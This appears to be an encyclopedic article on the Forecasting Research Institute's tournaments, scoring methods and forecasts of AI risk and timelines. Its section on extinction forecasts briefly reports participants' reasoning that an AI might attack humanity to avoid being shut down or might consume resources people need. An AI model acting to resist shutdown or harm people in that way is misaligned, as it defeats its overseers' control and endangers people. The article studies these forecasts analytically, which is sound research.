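# The Forecasting Research Institute's tournaments and expert panels on AI, and their use in public policy

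## The institute, superforecasters and how forecasts are scored

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) is a research organisation that collects numerical forecasts on contested public questions, chiefly the progress, effects and dangers of artificial intelligence. It usually puts the same questions to specialists and to "superforecasters", generalists named for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and publishes both sets of answers. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, co-founded FRI and is its chief scientist. *Announcing the Forecasting Research Institute (we're hiring)* (Tegan, 2022) introduced FRI to the public in December 2022. By then the team had run its first large project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), on threats to humanity over the coming century.

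Officials who need forecasts about AI face a problem, because the people who know most about the newest systems also sell them. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Two months later Anthropic told the White House's science office to expect, by 2027, AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected artificial general intelligence within Donald Trump's second term, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected it in five to ten years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares these statements with forecasts from people who mostly work outside these companies. The company leaders may well forecast better than outsiders, but officials can't tell that from the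 leaders' word alone. Outside forecasts at least show how unusual the leaders' views are.

Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, made a related complaint about policy debates in a conversation with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said speakers at congressional hearings on AI assume the risks are large enough to matter but rarely give the number they start from. He drew a contrast with economists, who have surveyed professional forecasters about inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s, so anyone who disagrees with the consensus can say by how much.

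*About FRI* says the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) offers policymakers panels of experts and skilled forecasters, forecasts of what particular policies would achieve, and ways of rewarding honest answers about the distant future. FRI's chief executive wrote in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that FRI recruits experts partly because ordinary forecasting websites do not attract the specialists whom governments consult, and because a government report cannot easily cite an online crowd. Karger also thought that a policymaker would struggle to act on a "black box number" with no argument behind it, so FRI asks for written reasons along with probabilities.

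Most of FRI's disclosed funding comes from one philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. It recommended $1,071,000 over two years for a panel of AI experts, which became the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey. A second donor, Craig Falls, also supported the panel. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025) records a larger award of $10,080,000 over three years, partly to make forecasting more relevant to "high-stakes policy decisions". This funding means that AI companies do not choose the questions or control the published numbers. FRI is still not neutral in every respect. Open Philanthropy made the panel grant under its programme on the risks of advanced AI, FRI has advised AI companies on their safety policies, and 20 of the panel's first 339 experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind,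 Meta or Nvidia.

### Where superforecasters come from

The word "superforecaster" dates from a forecasting tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2011. IARPA wanted to find better ways of eliciting and combining probability judgments, and five university-based groups competed. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers belonged to the group behind the Good Judgment Project. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project worked over the tournament's first two years.

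Volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree put probabilities on 199 geopolitical questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012. They could revise their answers until a question closed. After the first year, the researchers sorted the 60 most accurate people, the top 2%, into five teams of twelve. In the second year, they beat every other group by a wide margin. If their first-year ranking had been due to luck, they should have drifted back towards the average. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they kept up their accuracy for two years in a row.

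The comparison does not isolate individual talent, because the top performers now also worked with one another, and teamwork improved accuracy for ordinary participants too. Still, the record is strong. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, counted more than 150,000 forecasts from 743 participants over those two years. The Good Judgment Project's combined forecasts also beat a prediction market of professional analysts with access to classified information by 25 to 30%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

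Forecasters can now also become superforecasters through Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site run by Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project. The company promotes some of the site's best users, and the site's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* lists the requirements as "elite accuracy, along with quality comments and collegiality". Most of the superforecasters in FRI's studies qualified through the IARPA tournament.

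The superforecasters showed their skill on tournament questions about elections, leaders, conflicts and similar topics. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. AI Impacts notes that the organisers picked questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. FRI asks the same people about AI capabilities in 2030 and human extinction by 2100, where the horizon is many times longer and the probability may be well under 1%.

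Even within the tournament, superforecasters were much less accurate when they looked a few months further ahead. On an error scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst), they averaged 0.07 for forecasts made in a question's last week and 0.25 for those made in its first. Untrained people working alone scored 0.26 in the last week, so superforecasters were about as accurate at the start of a question as untrained people were at the end. There is no evidence in the record of how much of this advantage remains over decades, or for a technology without much history to extrapolate from. FRI's chief executive has reported being "underwhelmed" by how both superforecasters and typical experts have done at forecasting AI capabilities.

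### The Brier score

Scoring starts with a resolution, the ruling on what happened. The organisers need to fix the criteria for it in advance, or two people who disagreed can both claim to have been right. FRI had to drop one early question for its AI panel, on the use of AI in school lessons, because forecasters had read it in opposite ways. Once a yes/no question is resolved, the usual measure is the Brier score, which was developed to grade weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better.

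Suppose forecaster A gives an event a 10% chance, forecaster B gives it 30%, and it happens. A scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and B scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. B did better because a lower score is better, though neither did well. If the event had not happened, A would have scored 0.01 and B 0.09. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Mellers and colleagues and Good Judgment Open use an older form that adds the squared error on "no" to the squared error on "yes". For a yes/no question, this doubles every score, so A's 0.81 becomes 1.62. The tournament figures above are on that doubled scale.

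Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term depends only on the belief, while the second is zero when the report matches the belief and grows with any exaggeration or hedging. Statisticians call a scoring rule that rewards honesty in this way "proper". The incentive weakens when only the top few forecasters win prizes, because a risky forecast may then have a better chance of winning than an honest one. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this complication in their own use of prizes.

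One result proves very little, because events with a true probability of 10% still happen one time in ten. A may have been right. Scores become informative over many questions, which is why the tournament needed 199 of them.

### Rare events

The score barely distinguishes between forecasts of very small probabilities. If one forecaster gives an event a 0.4% chance, another gives it 3%, and the event does not happen, their scores are 0.000016 and 0.0009. The gap is less than 0.001, about a ninetieth of the gap between A and B when their event failed to occur. The difference between the forecasts still matters to a policymaker, because a 3% chance of catastrophe is more than seven times a 0.4% chance and would justify far more spending on prevention.

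The ranking of forecasters on rare events depends on whether one of those events happens to occur in the sample. If the true chance of an event is 3%, it still fails to happen 97 times in 100, and each time the person who said 0.4% scores better than the person who said 3%. Adding questions corrects this only slowly. Over 20 independent events, each with a true chance of 3%, there is a 54% chance that none occurs and the less accurate forecaster stays ahead. When one does occur, the 0.4% forecast scores 0.992 and the 3% forecast scores 0.941, where lower is better. That difference outweighs the 0.4% forecaster's gains from about 57 questions on which the event didn't happen.

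A different scoring formula would not fix the comparison, because there is too little evidence. Forecasters' estimates of human extinction cannot be checked against dozens of independent cases, and if extinction happened, no one would be left to score them. Karger conceded the wider point when he told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". FRI can document that two groups differ on such a risk and score them on nearer, more likely events, but it cannot use scoring to determine the right answer on the risk itself.

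### Medians, conditions and missing answers

FRI generally reports a group's view as its median forecast, which is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size. If five people say 1%, 2%, 3%, 10% and 60%, the median is 3%, while the average is about 15% because of the one high answer. Using the median keeps a few extreme answers from skewing the summary, but it also hides them, even though the person who said 60% may be the one worth hearing from on a question about catastrophe.

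Forecasts of quantities, such as AI's share of electricity use, involve two medians: each person's own and the median across the group. FRI asks each person for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, the values that they think the truth has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. "The median expert expects 7%" means that 7% is the median of the experts' 50th percentiles, and does not show how sure any of them is. At the 25th percentile, the scoring rule penalizes an overestimate three times as much as an underestimate of the same size, and at the 75th it does the reverse. Forecasters again get the best score, on average, by reporting what they believe.

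A conditional forecast is the probability of an event, assuming something else happens first. An official deciding whether to require a safeguard wants two of them, one for the risk with the safeguard and one for the risk without it. FRI's chief executive thinks these forecasts are often the most helpful to decision-makers and that prediction markets are poor at producing them. They are harder to check than plain forecasts because only one of the two conditions will occur, so the forecast for the other can never be scored. They can also mislead. Forecasters might give a higher risk of disaster if a government passes a strict law, simply because governments pass such laws when they are already alarmed. To isolate the law's effect, the question has to specify that everything else stays the same.

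Some questions never resolve, or resolve too late to help current officeholders. For these, FRI has worked on intersubjective questions, which score people against other people's answers. In one version, reciprocal scoring, each forecaster tries to predict the answer that another group of capable forecasters will give. Because the forecasters can't coordinate, their best strategy should be to think the question through carefully and give the answer they reach. This fails if the group shares a mistake, because forecasters who also make it will score better than those who avoid it. Murphy and colleagues prefer real data where it exists. Where it doesn't, they plan to ask panelists on the due date for their best estimate of the true answer. When they published in November 2025, they were still testing which intersubjective measure to adopt.

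One LEAP question asks what share of panelists will say, at the end of 2030, that a "rapid" scenario best matches the progress of AI. The experts' average answer was 23%. FRI at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the expected share of panelists who choose a scenario is not the probability of that scenario. For example, a forecaster might see a 25% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that 80% of panelists choose "rapid", and expect only 4% to choose it otherwise. The expected share is then 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 4, or 23%. Another forecaster might also answer 23% while being certain that progress will be middling, because they expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. After readers objected, as a comment under *Introducing LEAP* records, FRI reworded the result as a forecast of what panelists will say.

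## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) forecast the chance that humanity would suffer a catastrophe or go extinct this century, and tried to persuade one another. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats. On the questions where the two groups differed most, their forecasts ended almost as far apart as they began, although the organisers had expected months of argument to bring them closer together.

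### Recruitment

In spring 2022, Tetlock's research team advertised for specialists on the forum of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can and often rank human extinction among the most pressing problems. The advertisement, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), invited people who had studied existential risks "formally or informally" and could spend at least three hours a week on the tournament for 12 to 16 weeks. Pay ranged from $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Open Philanthropy did not fund the tournament.

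Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third person settled their disagreements. The resulting pool of experts included people who worked on AI, nuclear or biological risk and people who studied existential risk in general.

FRI's posts appear to swap the sizes of the two groups. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI risk. That is possible only if there were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

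### Stages, arguments and prizes

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, which gave the organisers a baseline for measuring the effect of later discussion. They then joined teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team could also read another team's arguments. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022.

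The tournament had 59 questions. Many concerned the near future, such as the cost of computing for the largest AI experiment by 2024, and the organisers hoped that the answers would serve as early warnings about more distant risks. Each participant had at least 15 assigned questions to concentrate on. Participants explained their forecasts in writing, and each team compiled a "rationale" setting out the main arguments for high and low forecasts. According to Avital Morris, who wrote about the tournament's lessons with FRI, participants wrote more than five million words in total.

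The organisers used reciprocal scoring for all dates after 2030, which were too far off for prizes based on the outcome. Each participant gave a personal forecast and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. The organisers gave bonuses to those who predicted the others well and who wrote persuasive rationales. Participants therefore earned nothing directly from their own forecasts for 2100, and readers have to trust that those forecasts were sincere. In his review of the results, *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that this was reasonable because, with probabilities this low, participants had little money or credibility to gain by distorting their answers.

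### Forecasts of extinction and catastrophe

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of all living people within five years. This threshold is high; Alexander notes that the Black Death killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades. The tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000.

The table gives each group's median probability by 2100. For a single hazard, the expert column covers specialists in that hazard.

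| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) describes AI as the topic the groups disagreed on most and nuclear war as the one they disagreed on least. That is true in percentage points, but the ratios are similar. The nuclear experts' median estimate for extinction from nuclear war is about seven times the superforecasters', and the AI experts' median for extinction from AI is about eight times the superforecasters'. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks, so part of the disagreement seems to be about how fragile humanity is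 in general.

The superforecasters did not regard AI as the likeliest cause of a catastrophe. They regarded it as the likeliest cause of extinction.

| Superforecasters' medians by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |

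Dividing the extinction forecasts by the catastrophe forecasts suggests that participants expected roughly one in six AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with one in 54 nuclear catastrophes. The threshold of 5,000 survivors explains much of this difference. A nuclear war would leave people alive on remote islands, whereas an AI system could, in principle, search for them. Many participants doubted that it would. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes, none of whom would threaten an AI or be worth the effort of killing. Others expected people to fight back, or governments to keep AI away from nuclear weapons. Other participants argued that an AI might attack humanity to avoid being shut down, or use up resources that people need to live, and that one careless developer would be enough to cause this.

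The pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament. The team left those questions out of the main event because FRI's funders worried that discussing biological threats at length might spread dangerous ideas. The figures in the table do not add up to the totals, because participants answered the overall question separately and medians of separate questions need not sum. For example, the superforecasters' extinction estimates for the five causes sum to less than 0.5%, while their estimate for extinction from any cause was 1%.

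Both groups thought AI was very unlikely to cause human extinction by 2030. Superforecasters put the probability at 0.0001%, or one in a million, and AI experts put it at 0.02%.

The superforecasters treated AI as a priority despite their low estimates of its risk. In surveys before and after the tournament, FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. FRI also asked them to divide $50 billion in an imaginary world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. In the later survey, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second on this question. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin, even though they thought nuclear risk should get more money overall. The two groups' agreement on where to put extra resources may be more useful to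 a government setting a budget than their dispute over probabilities.

Reciprocal scoring seems to favour the lower estimates, because in both groups the people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts gave a median of 0.24% for AI causing extinction by 2100, against 3% for AI experts as a whole, and the top fifth of superforecasters gave 0.088%. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and were no better at predicting experts. Hadshar acknowledges that superforecasters form a small social circle and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have known what their friends would say.

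### Forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive

To forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, forecasters need a finish line that everyone accepts. One XPT question left the ruling to a single person. It asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of superintelligent machines, would affirm that AGI existed by a given year. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports these medians:

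| Bostrom affirms AGI by | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 | People answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 27 to 32 |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 12 to 15 |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% | 5 |

The 9% estimate for 2030 is the median of five people's answers, so one more or one fewer respondent could have considerably changed the gap between it and the 1% estimate. The gap between superforecasters and all experts for 2050 is based on more answers, though still not many. Most of the difference is gone in the forecasts for 2100. Both groups thought AGI was probable this century, so the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction did not depend on AI progress stalling.

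A second question defined AGI by specific abilities instead of relying on anyone's opinion of what counts. Participants forecast when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test against hostile questioners, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The AI experts' median was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2100, based on nine responses.

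After the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, FRI asked a larger number of participants some related questions. This survey offered no rewards for accuracy and involved no discussion. It defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or a change just as profound. Superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, and AI experts gave 20%. Both figures are well below the chances the same groups gave that Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2050, even though that date is twenty years earlier. Participants may have thought that Bostrom would use a looser definition.

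Other answers were inconsistent. The survey asked for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which it defined as a year in which world output exceeded any previous year's by more than 15%. AI experts put the chance at 15%. The survey also asked for the chance of such a year by 2100, without mentioning transformative AI, and the same group said 5%. Any such year before 2070 is also before 2100, so the second number can't be lower than the first. The superforecasters made a smaller version of the same mistake, answering 3.8% and 3%. The 2100 question had also appeared in the tournament, where five AI experts gave a median of 25%, compared with 5% from the 23 who answered it in the survey.

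The survey also asked how likely extinction would be if AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, up from the same people's median of 0.225% for AI extinction in the tournament. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, so it was six times the superforecasters' even when both groups assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070.

### Four months of argument

Views hardly converged. FRI's announcement reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and despite the money offered for persuading others. Superforecasters did move closer to one another between the start and the end, with the standard deviation of their answers falling by 38% on the date of advanced AI and by 42% on the Bostrom question. Among AI experts it rose by 35% on the first question and 207% on the second, although five people answered the second, so one or two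 of them changing their minds could explain the whole increase.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote on the website LessWrong that his team's discussions reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks, with more than two months left. The organisers had spread everyone's attention over 59 questions, but he would have preferred to concentrate on a few key disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would pass from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters thought that recent progress in AI was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who found it deeply mysterious how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed that person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation, which made the problem seem solvable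 to them.

Other participants blamed the format. They exchanged written comments on a website and often waited more than a week for a reply. One participant, who had forgotten the details by the time replies came, had spent 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics and found it hard to feel any connection to a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. These accounts come from a few people, but they suggest that the XPT was a weaker test of persuasion than its four months of paid debate would imply.

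FRI's researchers have not concluded that the format caused the stalemate. The peer-reviewed paper *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) points to the participants' psychology. It argues that the stalemate would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence impartially, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do this more freely when they can't be proved wrong for decades. In support, it reports that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

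The tournament's design had a weakness, because experts and superforecasters agreed on many of the near-term questions that the organisers had chosen as early warnings. Morris concludes that if worried and unworried people make the same forecasts for 2030, the outcomes can't show who is right about 2100. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, FRI's later scoring of the forecasts, found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

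Views also changed little at first after the tournament, which ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In May 2023, after the release of the more capable GPT-4, FRI asked a few participants whether they wanted to revise their forecasts, and most did not.

According to Morris, FRI planned two changes to future debates in response. Each side would have to show that it understood the other's arguments before rebutting them. Both sides would also spend their time looking for near-term events that would change their minds about the long-term risk, and would agree on those events in advance.

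### Doubts about the sample

Critics have questioned whether the experts were the right ones. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he met, though he dealt with only a small fraction of them. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of those he met. It seemed to him that people qualified as experts by having a respectable publication on some catastrophic risk. The forecasts attributed to "AI experts" in the XPT therefore do not come from the people who build the leading systems.

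The experts may also have been unusually worried to begin with. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. One commenter added that specialists who agree to spend months debating existential risk are probably more open to unusual ideas than those who decline. FRI acknowledged in its report that the experts who signed up could not be taken as representative of their fields. People who quote the 3% or 6% figure usually omit this caveat.

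Dropout made the problem worse, since 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts left before the end. If the experts who left were the ones who thought the risks were remote, the remaining group would look more alarmed than the original one. The opposite is also possible, and the dropout rates alone don't show which happened. Morris lists recruiting and keeping busy professionals among the practical lessons of the tournament.

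Some participants had doubts about the superforecasters too. In comments under Hadshar's post on AI risk, one recalled a teammate who believed humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Another remembered a forecaster who predicted that fewer than 100 more people would ever be born. One commenter believed that FRI had wrongly counted them as a superforecaster. Using medians would limit the effect of a few absurd answers but not of many careless ones, and nobody has shown how common careless answers were.

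Small samples are a much more serious problem for some of the results than for others. On the headline question about extinction from any cause, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval around the median was about twice the lower end for superforecasters and about three times the lower end for experts. These intervals show how much the median might change with a different sample of similar people, not how uncertain each person was. They suggest that the gap between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6% isn't just due to who was sampled from each group. There is no similar evidence that the result from the five AI experts on the Bostrom question would hold with a different sample.

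The Unjournal (2024), an organisation that publishes open evaluations of research, released an anonymous assessment of FRI's 2023 report in July 2024 and a second in August. Among other things, the evaluators asked for more statistical measures and more formal inference. The journal article, published in 2025, condensed the report from 754 pages to 18. The report had outlined several possible causes for the failure to converge, while the article leans towards the search for confirming evidence. The article also puts more stress on how limited even skilled forecasters are in predicting rare or unprecedented events. The Unjournal later used an AI model, Claude, to compare the two versions. According to Claude's comparison, some of the changes might reflect the evaluators' comments, but several major suggestions, including the extra statistics, were not adopted. The Unjournal acknowledged that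 the evaluators or Claude might be wrong, or that the suggested changes might not have been warranted, and invited the authors to respond.

Another objection is that FRI's definitions of extinction and catastrophe both exclude a world in which AI permanently takes control but leaves most people alive, an outcome that many who worry about AI fear. The XPT's figures for AI estimate the probability of mass death, so a policymaker worried about loss of control needs a different number. A commenter on Hadshar's post guessed that the organisers had picked outcomes that were easier to define, and said that a follow-up project had asked about a broader range.

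### The answer-format experiment

FRI also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public, and their answers depended heavily on how it asked the question. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, close to the experts' 6%. Their median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first read ten examples of probabilities written as odds, such as a 1-in-2 chance that a fair coin lands tails, a 1-in-300,000 chance that a person is killed by lightning in their lifetime, and a 1-in-10,000,000 chance that a random newborn becomes US president. Respondents then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction. The median was 1 in 15 million, lower than in the first survey by a factor of 750,000. The median for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million.

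The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. Percentages may push people towards numbers between 1 and 99, since few people use a figure like 0.00001% in daily life. The examples may have pushed answers in the other direction by presenting very long odds as normal. Readers who debated the result disagreed about which effect was stronger, and one proposed running the survey again with the formats and examples swapped. Either way, neither the public's 5% nor its 1 in 15 million should be cited as a considered belief.

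FRI did not run the experiment on the tournament's experts or superforecasters, so nobody knows whether the same thing happened to them. An FRI employee, speaking personally, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team but thought that it probably mattered less in the tournament, because most of the experts had already formed views on the subject and superforecasters are more comfortable with probabilities than the average graduate. One critic accepted both points but replied that even if the format moved superforecasters' estimates by a factor of only a thousand, those estimates would still be meaningless as guides to policy.

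The tournament's own background material may have anchored some participants' estimates of AI risk. It listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant, who put AI extinction at 22%, suspected that others had treated the philosopher Toby Ord's well-known estimate of 10% as the highest they could respectably give. The experts' median of 3% is consistent with that suspicion, but they might have given the same answer without the list. The superforecasters saw the same material and gave far lower estimates.

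Morris thinks FRI can test how reliable forecasts of tiny probabilities are. Researchers could check whether forecasters contradict themselves, or have them forecast events in simulated worlds where the true probability is known. They could also ask forecasters whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. That method would need care, because lightning was among the examples FRI showed people before they answered 1 in 15 million. Reliability matters for policy because some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't tell a 0.001% risk from one a thousand times smaller, governments should treat the smaller risk as if it were the larger.

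## How the 2022 forecasts had fared by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, covering AI, biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. In September, the Forecasting Research Institute published a comparison of the forecasts with the outcomes. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more, and overestimated progress in climate technology. The institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), counts 172 questions in total, where earlier accounts counted 59, apparently because it treats each date within a question as a separate question.

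Some questions had yes/no answers and others asked for a price or a test score, so the raw errors were in different units. FRI reported accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. The most accurate group of participants finished 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate. If the scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of that size would move someone from the middle of the field to ahead of 57% of it. The gap was not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it.

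FRI also scored a sample of educated members of the public. Their score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, and about 97% of participants would beat it. Some of that gap may be due to effort, since tournament participants had months to read and argue.

### The AI results

Three of the AI questions used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems for comparing AI systems. MATH contains problems from mathematics contests, and the system has to produce its own answer. MMLU contains multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. QuALITY tests reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions about long passages. A fourth question asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which secondary-school students write full proofs for six problems over two days. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

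The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The experts did better on all four, but still gave each result less than a 50% chance, and the Olympiad result less than 10%. Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026 were also mostly too low, and superforecasters were again further off than experts, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

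Within a year of the tournament, some of the superforecasters' forecasts already looked too low. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had been commissioning forecasts of MATH and MMLU since 2021, and his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compared forecasts from several groups. When the XPT began, the best published score on MATH was about 7%. In July 2022, Google's Minerva model reached 50%. In the tournament's opening stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, meaning they saw about a one in twenty chance of a higher score. By June 2023, the record was 69.6%. The superforecasters had raised their forecasts by the final stage, but they were still too low.

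Steinhardt offers two explanations that have little to do with understanding AI. Minerva came out close to the deadline for the opening forecasts, so the experts may have heard about it in time, and some superforecasters may have run out of time to do the question properly. Neither explains why the superforecasters were still behind in October, when everyone had had three months to learn about Minerva. At least one participant had taken the news into account, noting in a written rationale that earlier forecasters had predicted 12.7% on MATH against an actual 50.3%, and treating this as a warning against underestimating progress again.

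Better forecasts were possible at the time. In July 2022 Steinhardt published predictions for the following June, and both results fell comfortably inside his expected range. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Steinhardt ranked the XPT's AI experts below himself and Metaculus, and its superforecasters below the experts. His ranking of the XPT groups was provisional because they had forecast 2024, not 2023. He judged them against Metaculus's latest expectations instead of real scores. The experts also ranked above the superforecasters in the 2025 results.

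In a comment on Steinhardt's post, an XPT participant said they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score months before it was public. Other commenters argued about whether using such knowledge would have been improper. For officials, the episode shows a limit of outside panels, since a company may already have the answer to questions like these.

By January 2025, language models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which introduced a harder test partly for that reason. The XPT experts' median forecast for 2024 on MATH had been 80%. A separate Metaculus question, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (2021), resolved at 94.8%. It had its own rules and closing date, so its answer isn't the one FRI used for scoring.

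Scores on MATH depend on whether a model is allowed to run code. In August 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code scored 84.3%, compared with a record of 69.6% for systems that couldn't. One commenter on Steinhardt's post asked why the higher score shouldn't count. Another replied that the problems are meant to be solved without a calculator, since a short program can try a thousand possible answers and pick out the one that works.

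### Why the groups tied overall

The four AI results cover about a tenth of the 38 questions. The experts made errors on other questions, and two of the largest were about climate technology.

| Outcome in 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

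Superforecasters expected 32 times as much carbon capture as there was, and experts expected 60 times as much. Superforecasters also underestimated the cost of hydrogen by $3, and experts by $4. The experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

The other questions could easily cancel the experts' lead on AI, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the four AI outcomes were yes/no questions and each group's figure were one person's forecast. The superforecasters' average Brier score would be 0.82 and the experts' 0.58, both far worse than a constant answer of 50% would score. Averaged over all 38 questions, the experts' lead on these four comes to about 0.025 a question. Superforecasters would make that up by answering 3% where experts answered 17% on each of the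 other 34, if none of those events happened. FRI also had to score forecasts of quantities, so this calculation only indicates scale.

Superforecasters did worse than experts on questions about AI capabilities, so the tie shouldn't reassure anyone who wants to use superforecasters for those questions. It is also weak evidence of any particular expert's accuracy, because FRI scored experts on questions in their own fields, and the experts who made the good AI forecasts did not necessarily make the bad climate ones.

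### Simple rules and group medians

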